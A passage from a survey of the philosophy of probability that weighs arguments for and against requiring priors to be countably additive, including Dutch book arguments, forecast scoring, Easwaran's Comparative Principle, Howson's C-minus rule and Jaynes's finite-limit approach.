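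Stinchcombe thinks the tie involves very little dominance. For any positive amount, the improvement is smaller than that amount with probability 1. The person's expected loss from such an exchange is also 0. The tie is therefore a milder problem than the sure loss of 0.98 units that someone with a uniform prior can suffer when she learns which group her integer is in.

The 2026 conference paper *Savage Without Monotonicity* examines when Savage's theory leads to an event like A. If there are countably many states, P6 gives each one probability 0, so the states themselves are the null sets and A contains all of them. The forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents the same result in reply to people who defend expected utility as protection against exploitation.

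If there are uncountably many states, we can't list them one by one, but the problem still arises whenever a sequence of null sets has a union with positive probability. If we remove from each set whatever appeared in an earlier one, we get disjoint null sets with the same union. So a prior can avoid the problem only if every countable union of null sets is null.

Whether a prior on all subsets of an uncountable set can satisfy both this condition and Savage's axioms again depends on set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* rules out such priors by assuming Kurt Gödel's *axiom of constructibility*, which says that every set can be built in a possibly infinite sequence of steps, each adding only sets definable from earlier ones. This axiom implies the continuum hypothesis and doesn't follow from the usual axioms of set theory. Proving that the dominance problem arises therefore requires constructibility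 or a similar axiom when the state space is uncountable, but not when it is the integers.

The paper lists five conditions that would block the construction, including countable additivity, which would give A probability 0. We could also restrict the acts, for example to simple ones, or the outcomes, for example to whole-number utilities, in which case g would have to gain at least 1 unit throughout A. We could restrict the states too, but having only finitely many would violate P6.

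The fifth condition is an explicit axiom that g is better than f whenever it is better throughout an event of positive probability. We can't add this to Savage's seven axioms, because they already imply that she is indifferent. Suppose she maximizes expected utility and uses dominance only to break ties. Let h pay 2 on the integer 0, −1 on the integer 1, and nothing on any other integer. Under a diffuse prior, h ties with a payoff of 0 and with the gamble that pays 1/(1 + |n|). Dominance breaks neither tie, because h is better in one state and worse in another. But she prefers the gamble to 0, which it dominates, so her indifference is not transitive and she violates P1.

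Seidenfeld and Schervish had already connected dominance with the choice of prizes in *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983). They argue that three claims can't all be true: that avoiding sure losses is the standard for coherent beliefs, that merely finitely additive probabilities are coherent, and that a rational person's preferences need not include prizes with the same value in every state.

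Suppose the only prizes are certificates that each give 1/(1 + |n|) units of utility if the integer is n. For someone with a diffuse prior, a hundred certificates have an expected utility of 0, so she is willing to give them away for nothing. Measured in certificates, this is a sure loss of a fixed size. With a countably additive prior, a certificate that gives positive utility in every state has positive expected utility.

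Savage avoids this conflict by assuming prizes whose utility is the same in every state. De Finetti needs such prizes too, since he measures a sure loss in fixed units of utility. But then we can't derive a person's probabilities from preferences alone, because we must also assume that some prizes have constant utility.

### Adding states

Stinchcombe tries to explain all these problems at once by replacing a finitely additive prior with a countably additive one on a larger set of states. The original events keep their probabilities, and each original act has an extended version with essentially the same distribution of outcomes.

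For a uniform prior over the integers, it works to add a point at infinity for every free ultrafilter. One point isn't enough, because the even numbers have probability 1/2 and a single point would have to count as either even or odd. A new point belongs to the extended version of an event if its ultrafilter contains that event. All the probability lies on the new points, where the extended version of the gamble that pays 1/(1 + |n|) pays exactly 0. The gamble pays more than 0 only on the ordinary integers, which together have probability 0.

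The larger space also explains a sure loss that Ernest Adams described in 1962. It uses the prior from Dubins's example, where a fair coin decides between a countably additive draw and a diffuse one. For each positive integer n, a person can take a bet in which she receives 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ units whatever the integer is and loses 0.8 units if it is n. The integer is n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each bet has a positive expected value. But if she takes all of them, she receives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.5 units and loses 0.8 units on whichever integer comes up, so she is certain to lose 0.3 units overall.

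On the larger space, one of the new points occurs with probability 1/2. None of her bets costs her anything there, so she gains 0.5. With probability 1/2 an ordinary integer occurs, and she loses 0.3. Her average gain is 0.1, which equals the sum of the bets' expected values. According to Stinchcombe, the loss seems sure only because we ignore a set of states with positive probability.

He accepts that some sets in the larger space have no probability, and that the space can have strange mathematical properties, especially if we want it to be as small as possible. He still suggests that the larger space may be the truer description of what could happen.

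That seems reasonable if the diffuse prior is a convenient way to describe a number too large to matter individually. It is much less convincing if the person is certain the unknown number is an ordinary integer. She then has no reason to expect a new point to occur, and she has lost 0.3 units whichever integer she finds.

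## Must a rational prior be countably additive?

Savage's axioms allow a prior that is only finitely additive, so anyone who wants to forbid such priors needs another argument. Countable additivity could be a norm that every rational prior must obey, a convention that makes the mathematics easier, or an assumption that suits some problems and not others. Kolmogorov presented it as a convention and claimed only that researchers had found it useful. De Finetti was willing to assume it in particular problems, as Howson points out, and objected only to requiring it of every rational prior.

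### De Finetti's lottery

We can give equal probabilities to ten tickets or to a million, or spread probability evenly over all the points between 0 and 1. Countable additivity forbids equal treatment only when the tickets form an endless list. It then requires us to be at least 99.9% sure that the winning ticket is among the first N, for some number N, even if we have no idea how large N should be. De Finetti found it strange that anyone should have to hold such an opinion because of a purely formal axiom.

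One reply is that no physical process could pick an integer fairly, because any real mechanism would favour integers near the front of the list. Bartha, in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, answers with two coins that look the same, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If we pick one at random, we know that its chance of heads isn't 1/2, but our degree of belief in heads should still be 1/2. Similarly, someone may know that a mechanism favours some integers without knowing which ones. For every mechanism that favours 5 over 8, another does the opposite. Bartha admits that this doesn't settle the matter, since a critic who refuses to treat the integers alike can also refuse to treat the mechanisms alike.

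Howson thinks the lottery isn't a serious problem. Whatever number we name, the winning number is larger with probability 1. That is odd for a fair draw, but it isn't inconsistent, and anyone who treats all the tickets alike has to accept it.

### Selling a ticket on every integer

The best-known argument for requiring countable additivity is an infinite Dutch book, which Jon Williamson set out in 1999. Someone with a uniform prior sells a ticket on every integer, and each ticket pays 1 unit if its integer comes up. She gives each integer probability 0, so she considers 0 a fair price and receives nothing for the tickets. One ticket must win, so she is certain to lose 1 unit. If her prices added up to 0.4 instead, she would lose 0.6.

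When the prices add up to 1, no set of bets guarantees her a loss, as long as the total money exchanged in buying and selling them is finite. Suppose she buys a bet on each integer, with stakes that may differ. Each bet costs its stake times the integer's probability, so the total cost is a weighted average of the stakes. At least one stake is as large as this average, so she doesn't lose money if that bet wins.

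She could object that she has no reason to sell a ticket for exactly 0, since she gains nothing and might have to pay. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, follows Brian Skyrms in using only bets that she considers strictly favourable. She charges 1/3 of a unit for the first ticket, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. Each sale looks profitable to her, but she receives only 1/2 in total and has to pay 1.

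This change also keeps the argument from ruling out uniform distributions on an interval. If a dart is equally likely to hit any point between 0 and 1, each point has probability 0. Someone who sold a ticket on every point for 0 would be certain to lose 1 unit, so Williamson's version would rule out this distribution. If she instead charges something for every ticket, then because there are uncountably many points, there is some n for which she charges more than 1/n for infinitely many tickets, so she receives an infinite amount. Easwaran concludes that countable additivity is a natural place to stop rather than an arbitrary point short of complete additivity, which covers unions of any size.

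Seidenfeld and colleagues reply in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* that larger infinities matter again once conditional bets are allowed. The randomly falling meteorite, for example, lands within 30° of the equator with probability 1/2, but that probability is 1/3 given that it lands on a particular circle through the poles, if we treat all points on the circle alike. Someone who holds these probabilities will pay 0.49 for a ticket that pays 1 if the meteorite lands inside the band. For each circle, she will also pay 0.66 for a ticket that pays 1 if it lands outside the band, with the bet called off unless the meteorite lands on that circle. Only one circle bet takes effect, so she pays 1.15 in total and gets back 1, even though she considered every bet favourable and her prior is countably additive.

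The small advantages no longer add up to infinity, because all but one of the circle bets are called off. Easwaran can avoid this loss by using Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities, but those probabilities presuppose countable additivity.

### Which collections of bets count?

De Finetti thought the infinite Dutch book argument was circular. The person with the uniform prior values each sale at 0, but she values the whole collection at −1, because it loses 1 unit in every state, so she will turn it down if offered. To show that she is irrational, we have to assume that a collection of acceptable bets is itself acceptable. For finitely many bets, this follows from her own prior, since the expected value of a finite sum is the sum of the expected values. The same rule for infinitely many bets is a form of countable additivity, which is what she rejects.

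The rule can't hold for all infinite collections anyway. Vann McGee showed in 1999 that some collections guarantee a loss even to a person whose prior is countably additive. His example uses tosses of a fair coin:

| first tails | bet 1 | bet 2 | bet 3 | bet 4 | later bets | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toss 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| toss 2 | −1 | 12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| toss 3 | −1 | 0 | 32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
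| toss 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | −80 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected value of 1. For example, bet 2 loses 4 with probability 1/2 and wins 12 with probability 1/4. But the next bet cancels each win, and no later bet recovers the loss of 1 unit on bet 1, so anyone who takes all the bets loses 1 unit. (If the coin never lands tails, bet 1 loses 1 and the other bets have no effect.) Richard Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that a sure loss from infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality, since even a person with ordinary beliefs about a fair coin can suffer one.

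Williamson's requirement that only a finite amount change hands excludes McGee's bets. In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild prefers a condition from David Freedman's 2003 lecture notes. It requires the running total after any number of bets to stay within a fixed bound in every state. The tickets on the integers satisfy this condition, because the running total is 0 until she sells the winning ticket and −1 from then on. In McGee's example, the running total can exceed any bound. If the first tails comes on toss 4, for instance, the total is 79 after bet 4. Lopez-Wild argues that real bettors can't pay unlimited sums, and that a countably additive prior protects a person from all sure losses that meet the condition. He thinks it is irrational to risk a loss that such a prior would have prevented.

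He also describes the permitted collections as those that *converge in mean*, which requires the expected values of the running totals to approach the expected value of the final total. This description doesn't pick out the right collections, because it excludes every collection of fair bets that guarantees a loss. If every bet is fair, the expected running total is always 0, whereas a certain loss of 1 has an expected value of −1 under any prior. Freedman's bound does include the tickets on the integers, but only the dominated convergence theorem lets us infer a fair final total from bounded running totals, and that theorem fails for the person with the uniform prior. De Finetti's charge of circularity still applies. She can also keep her prior and avoid the loss by refusing the collection.

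Whether a prior is safe from sure loss depends on which collections of bets we admit. If we admit only finite collections, every finitely additive prior is safe. If we add infinite collections in which a finite amount changes hands, only countably additive priors are safe. If we also add McGee's collection, even the ordinary prior for a fair coin leads to a sure loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues credit Stern and Kadane (2015) with investigating which conditions allow us to combine infinitely many bets and when such combinations can justify countable additivity. A condition on the stakes is therefore a substantial premise, and defenders of the norm have to argue for it.

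De Finetti knew that people who dislike risk may refuse two bets together even if they would accept either one alone. According to Howson, de Finetti considered this harmless for the finite rules because their Dutch books need at most three bets, and utility is roughly proportional to money when the sums are small. That approximation is less reassuring with infinitely many bets, because small errors can add up.

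We could measure the stakes in utility instead. If utility is bounded, McGee's bets are impossible, which helps the defender of the norm. But then the values of bets don't always add up, even in finite collections. If a person's utility can't fall more than 10 units below its present level, twenty bets that would each lower it by 1 unit if it rains can't together lower it by 20. She has to judge a collection of bets by its overall result, and when she does, she refuses to sell the tickets on the integers. She can do this while obeying Savage's axioms. The Dutch book is still possible under the bound, because the tickets never lower her utility by more than 1 unit in total, but the argument's defender can no longer appeal to a general rule that the values of bets add up.

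### Infinitely many forecasts

De Finetti's other test of coherence, which penalizes squared errors, agrees with the betting test for finite collections of forecasts, but Schervish and colleagues show in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* that the two tests can disagree for infinite collections.

Suppose someone forecasts 0 for every positive integer. Her forecast for the winning number is off by 1 and all the others are exactly right, so her total penalty is 1. A rival forecasts 1/2 for the number 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. If the number n comes up, his penalty is

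1 − 2/2ⁿ + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3 − 2/2ⁿ.

His penalty is lower than hers if the number is 1 or 2, at 1/3 and 5/6 respectively. If the number is 3, he does worse than she does, with a penalty of about 1.08, and his penalty is higher still for every later number. Any other rival has the same problem unless his total penalty is infinite. His forecasts must approach 0, so he gains less and less when a large number comes up, while the squares of his other forecasts still add to his penalty. No rival can therefore beat her forecasts in every state, although selling tickets at prices equal to those forecasts would be certain to lose money.

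The difference arises because a bettor can abstain and be certain to get 0, while a forecaster has to name some numbers. Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for many other penalty rules, provided the forecaster's total error and total penalty both have finite expected values and the rules don't penalize very small differences too heavily.

Conditional forecasts are more vulnerable. In Dubins's example, a fair coin decides whether an integer comes from a countably additive prior (heads) or a diffuse one (tails). Someone with this prior forecasts 1/2 for heads, and 1 for heads given any particular integer. We penalize her for the first forecast and for the conditional forecast on the integer that comes up. Her total penalty is 0.25 if the coin lands heads and 1.25 if it lands tails. If she had forecast 0.75 in every case, her total penalty would have been 0.125 for heads and 1.125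 for tails, which is 0.125 lower either way.

This improvement is possible because her prior is not conglomerable, and it depends on how heavily we weight the conditional forecasts. If we multiply the penalty for integer n by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, no rival set of forecasts can beat hers by a fixed amount in every state. The argument from forecasts therefore adds little for someone who already accepts failures of conglomerability, and it gives no support to countable additivity if we score only unconditional forecasts.

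### When every ticket becomes more likely

Easwaran has another argument, based on an idea of Alexander Pruss, that doesn't involve bets. We compare the uniform lottery on the positive integers with one that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and picks the number of tosses. Ticket n has probability 0 of winning the uniform lottery and 1/2ⁿ of winning the coin lottery. Every ticket is therefore more likely to win the coin lottery, although each lottery has exactly one winner. If the tickets stood for rival scientific hypotheses, changing from the uniform prior to the coin prior would make every hypothesis more probable.

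Easwaran's *Comparative Principle* says that one probability function can't give a higher value than another to every member of a partition. The principle rules out every prior that isn't countably additive. Such a prior has a partition h₁, h₂, h₃, … whose probabilities add up to less than 1, say 0.7. We can add 0.15 to the first, 0.075 to the second and so on, and get a countably additive prior that makes all of them more probable. Easwaran's argument doesn't depend on the consequences of countable additivity, such as the mathematically convenient theorems it makes possible.

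But not everyone would want to switch to the coin lottery. A person who owns all the tickets above a million would win the uniform lottery with probability 1 but has almost no chance in the coin lottery. Easwaran thinks such cases make things worse, because each of this person's tickets is more likely to win the coin lottery. Someone who rejects countable additivity already denies that the probabilities of single tickets determine the probability of an infinite set of them, so she will expect this. The Comparative Principle makes her view look strange, but it doesn't give her an independent reason to abandon it.

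Seidenfeld and colleagues agree that the principle is equivalent to countable additivity for numerical probabilities, but they object that it sometimes leaves us with no prior. Suppose the events are the sentences we can build from infinitely many atomic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". We decide the truth of each atomic sentence by a coin toss and sort the atomic sentences into blocks of two, three, four and so on. Consider the sentences "block 1 is entirely true", "block 2 is the first block that is entirely true", "block 3 is the first", and so on. Their probabilities add up to less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

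Yet the sentences about blocks have no consequences in common except tautologies, because any sentence mentions finitely many atomic sentences, and the truth of a much later block implies nothing about those. Among these events, the sentences about blocks therefore count as a partition, and their probabilities should add up to 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt a 1985 theorem by M. Amer to show that every prior on these events violates the Comparative Principle, although uncountably many finitely additive priors exist. A defender of the principle can reply that we left out an event. If we allow infinitely long sentences, we can say "some block is entirely true", which has a probability below 1/2, and the conflict disappears. But then the principle governs which events we recognize as well as the probabilities we assign to them.

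The principle can also lead to complete additivity. Easwaran thought it couldn't, because no finitely additive prior gives positive probability to uncountably many disjoint events, so no prior can be better for every member of an uncountable partition. This is true of each partition separately, but Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the principle has stronger consequences when we apply it to many partitions at once.

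Suppose the number of states is the smallest uncountable infinity, each single state has probability 0, and every set of states is an event. In 1930, Stanisław Ulam showed how to arrange sets of states in a table with countably many rows and uncountably many columns. The sets in each column together cover all but countably many states, and sets in the same row never overlap. Under countable additivity, each column must contain a set with positive probability. There are only countably many rows, so some row must contain uncountably many such sets. Finitely many of these would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. A countably additive prior on these events must therefore put all its probability on countably many states, and so it is completely additive. The usual reply is to recognize fewer sets as events, which still allows the uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

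Even with the usual events, comparing events more finely than by their numerical probabilities creates a problem. Easwaran suggests that an outcome with probability 0 that might happen can be more likely than one that can't happen. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin and picks a number from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For every y between 0 and 1, we group three outcomes: heads with y, tails with y/2, and tails with y/2 + 1/2. If the coin landed heads, only one outcome in each group is possible, and if it landed tails, two are. If all the possible outcomes are equally likely, every group is more likely given tails than given heads. The principle forbids this, even though the number has an ordinary uniform distribution whether the coin lands heads or tails.

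Easwaran could answer that the groups are equally likely if we compare probability densities. When y lies in an interval of length 0.01, the two numbers for tails each lie in an interval of length 0.005, so the lengths of their intervals also add up to 0.01. He uses densities for one of his examples, though he doesn't think they always settle such comparisons. If he uses them here, he has to deny that two equally likely outcomes are together more likely than one.

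### Does certainty survive infinitely many steps?

In 2014, Howson thought that de Finetti had given compelling reasons against countable additivity and that the argument from sure losses was mistaken. In the posthumous *Beyond finite additivity*, he argues that probability should at least respect logical consequence, so someone who is certain of some premises should be certain of whatever follows from them.

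In ordinary first-order logic, every conclusion follows from finitely many of the premises, so finite additivity guarantees that whatever follows from statements with probability 1 also has probability 1. But statements about an infinite lottery go beyond that logic. Someone with a uniform prior gives probability 1 to "ticket 1 does not win", to "ticket 2 does not win", and so on for every ticket. Together, these statements imply that no ticket wins, yet she gives that conclusion probability 0. Howson proposes a rule he calls *C-minus*: if each of countably many statements has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rules out every diffuse prior over the integers.

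C-minus also rules out Dubins's example. For every integer n, the statement that we don't get both tails and n has probability 1. If all these statements are true, the coin landed heads, so C-minus requires heads to have probability 1 instead of 1/2. De Finetti had tried to make the example less troubling with a betting strategy of guessing heads if the integer is at most some cutoff and tails otherwise. With a cutoff of 10, the guess has a probability of about 0.9995 of being right, and a higher cutoff is always better. Howson accepts that the strategy is sound, but says that it doesn't resolve the conflict between the prior and the conditional probabilities. He also gives up his earlier solution of rejecting updating by Bayes' rule, because he now thinks that this amounts to abandoning Bayesianism.

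C-minus is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson leaves open whether we should adopt the stronger rule. If we keep the integer from Dubins's example but leave out the coin, every positive integer has positive probability. The only set with probability 1 is then the set of all positive integers, so C-minus holds trivially. But the probabilities of the single integers still add up to only 1/2, and the prior still isn't conglomerable over every countable partition. Whether a prior obeys C-minus can therefore depend on how much detail we include in the states.

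Howson doesn't extend the rule to uncountably many statements, since that would forbid continuous distributions. He argues that nobody measures a quantity exactly, so we only need probabilities for intervals, and an interval can't contain more than countably many disjoint subintervals. De Finetti could make a similar point about the lottery. Nobody could read out most of the integers, so the infinite list of premises is as much an idealization as an exact measurement.

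### Refusing to price a single ticket

Bartha wants to treat the tickets equally and still accept that vulnerability to a Dutch book shows irrationality. He thinks de Finetti was wrong to give each ticket a price of 0. Any positive price is too high, and 0 is too low, because a free ticket might win. So a person should have no price for a single ticket. Williamson's Dutch book then can't be constructed, and countable additivity isn't violated, because single tickets have no probabilities to add.

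She can still compare how likely tickets are to win. In Bartha's *relative bets*, she receives k units if A happens and pays 1 unit if B happens. If she finds this fair, she considers B k times as likely as A. She considers any two tickets equally likely, so for them k is 1. These comparisons follow rules much like finite additivity and Bayes' rule, and behave like the ratios of weights in an improper prior.

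Bartha allows her to give probability 1/2 to an even number. Suppose she also has a price for "even and greater than 2". If she buys a bet on an even number and sells a bet on an even number greater than 2, she is left with a ticket on 2, and the difference between the two prices is a price for that ticket. So if ticket 2 is to have no price, she must leave one of the two events without a price. This is hard to reconcile with treating the tickets alike, because moving every ticket up by two places turns the first event into the second. If shifts make no difference, both events have a price of 1/2, and ticket 2 has a price of 0.

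### Approaching infinity by finite steps

Edwin Jaynes thought that the whole dispute came from a careless use of infinity. He held that we should first solve a problem for a finite set and only then let the set grow. This helps explain the example of two random integers. If both are between 1 and 1,000, and the first is 7, the second is larger with probability 0.993. Before we see either number, the probability is 0.4995. This is the average of the conditional probabilities, which are low when the first number is near 1,000. The two probabilities agree in this way for any finite range. The conflict appears only if we take the limit for each first number separately and then ignore the numbers near the top of the range.

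This is a good solution for someone who believes the range is finite but doesn't know how large it is. It doesn't help someone who thinks every integer is possible, since no finite stage describes her opinions. Taking limits doesn't lead to countable additivity either. If we let the range grow and keep the limiting probabilities, each integer gets 0 and the even numbers get 1/2, as in de Finetti's lottery.

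Jaynes's approach to probability builds on Richard Cox's derivation of its rules, which appeared to yield only finite additivity. Terenin and Draper (2015) offer new axioms that extend the derivation to countable additivity. Priors that are only finitely additive obey all the finite rules, so any axioms that exclude them must include a further assumption about infinite cases, which de Finetti could also reject.

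### What the rule does to evidence

*Countable Additivity in the Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, a student thesis, finds that the arguments on both sides rest on two incompatible intuitions, one about adding probabilities and one about the possibility of equal probabilities. This describes the debate fairly. Each argument for countable additivity extends some principle from finite to infinite collections, whether of bets, tickets or premises, and a person with a uniform prior can consistently refuse the extension. Refusing still has drawbacks, such as the sure loss she can suffer when she learns which of infinitely many groups contains her integer.

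Even if countable additivity is only a convention, it can determine what a person learns from experience. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to a machine's never failing and 1/2 to its failing on some unknown day. If her prior is countably additive, there is some day N for which she gives probability at least 0.99 to the machine's failing by then, given that it ever fails. If it is still running after that day, her probability that it will never fail is at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 0.99. If her prior over the day of failure is diffuse, she gives probability 1 to the machine's surviving any finite period, even given that it will eventually fail. Her probability that it will never fail therefore stays at 1/2 however long it runs.

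Kevin Kelly, whose objection Bartha discusses, regards a countably additive prior as biased because it makes us expect any counterexample to a general hypothesis within some finite period rather than in the endless time after it. That expectation is reasonable for a machine whose parts wear out, and anyone who holds it has a good reason to use such a prior. If someone knows nothing about when the machine might fail, countable additivity gives her an opinion she didn't have. But without that opinion, no record of success, however long, can make her more confident that the machine will never fail.
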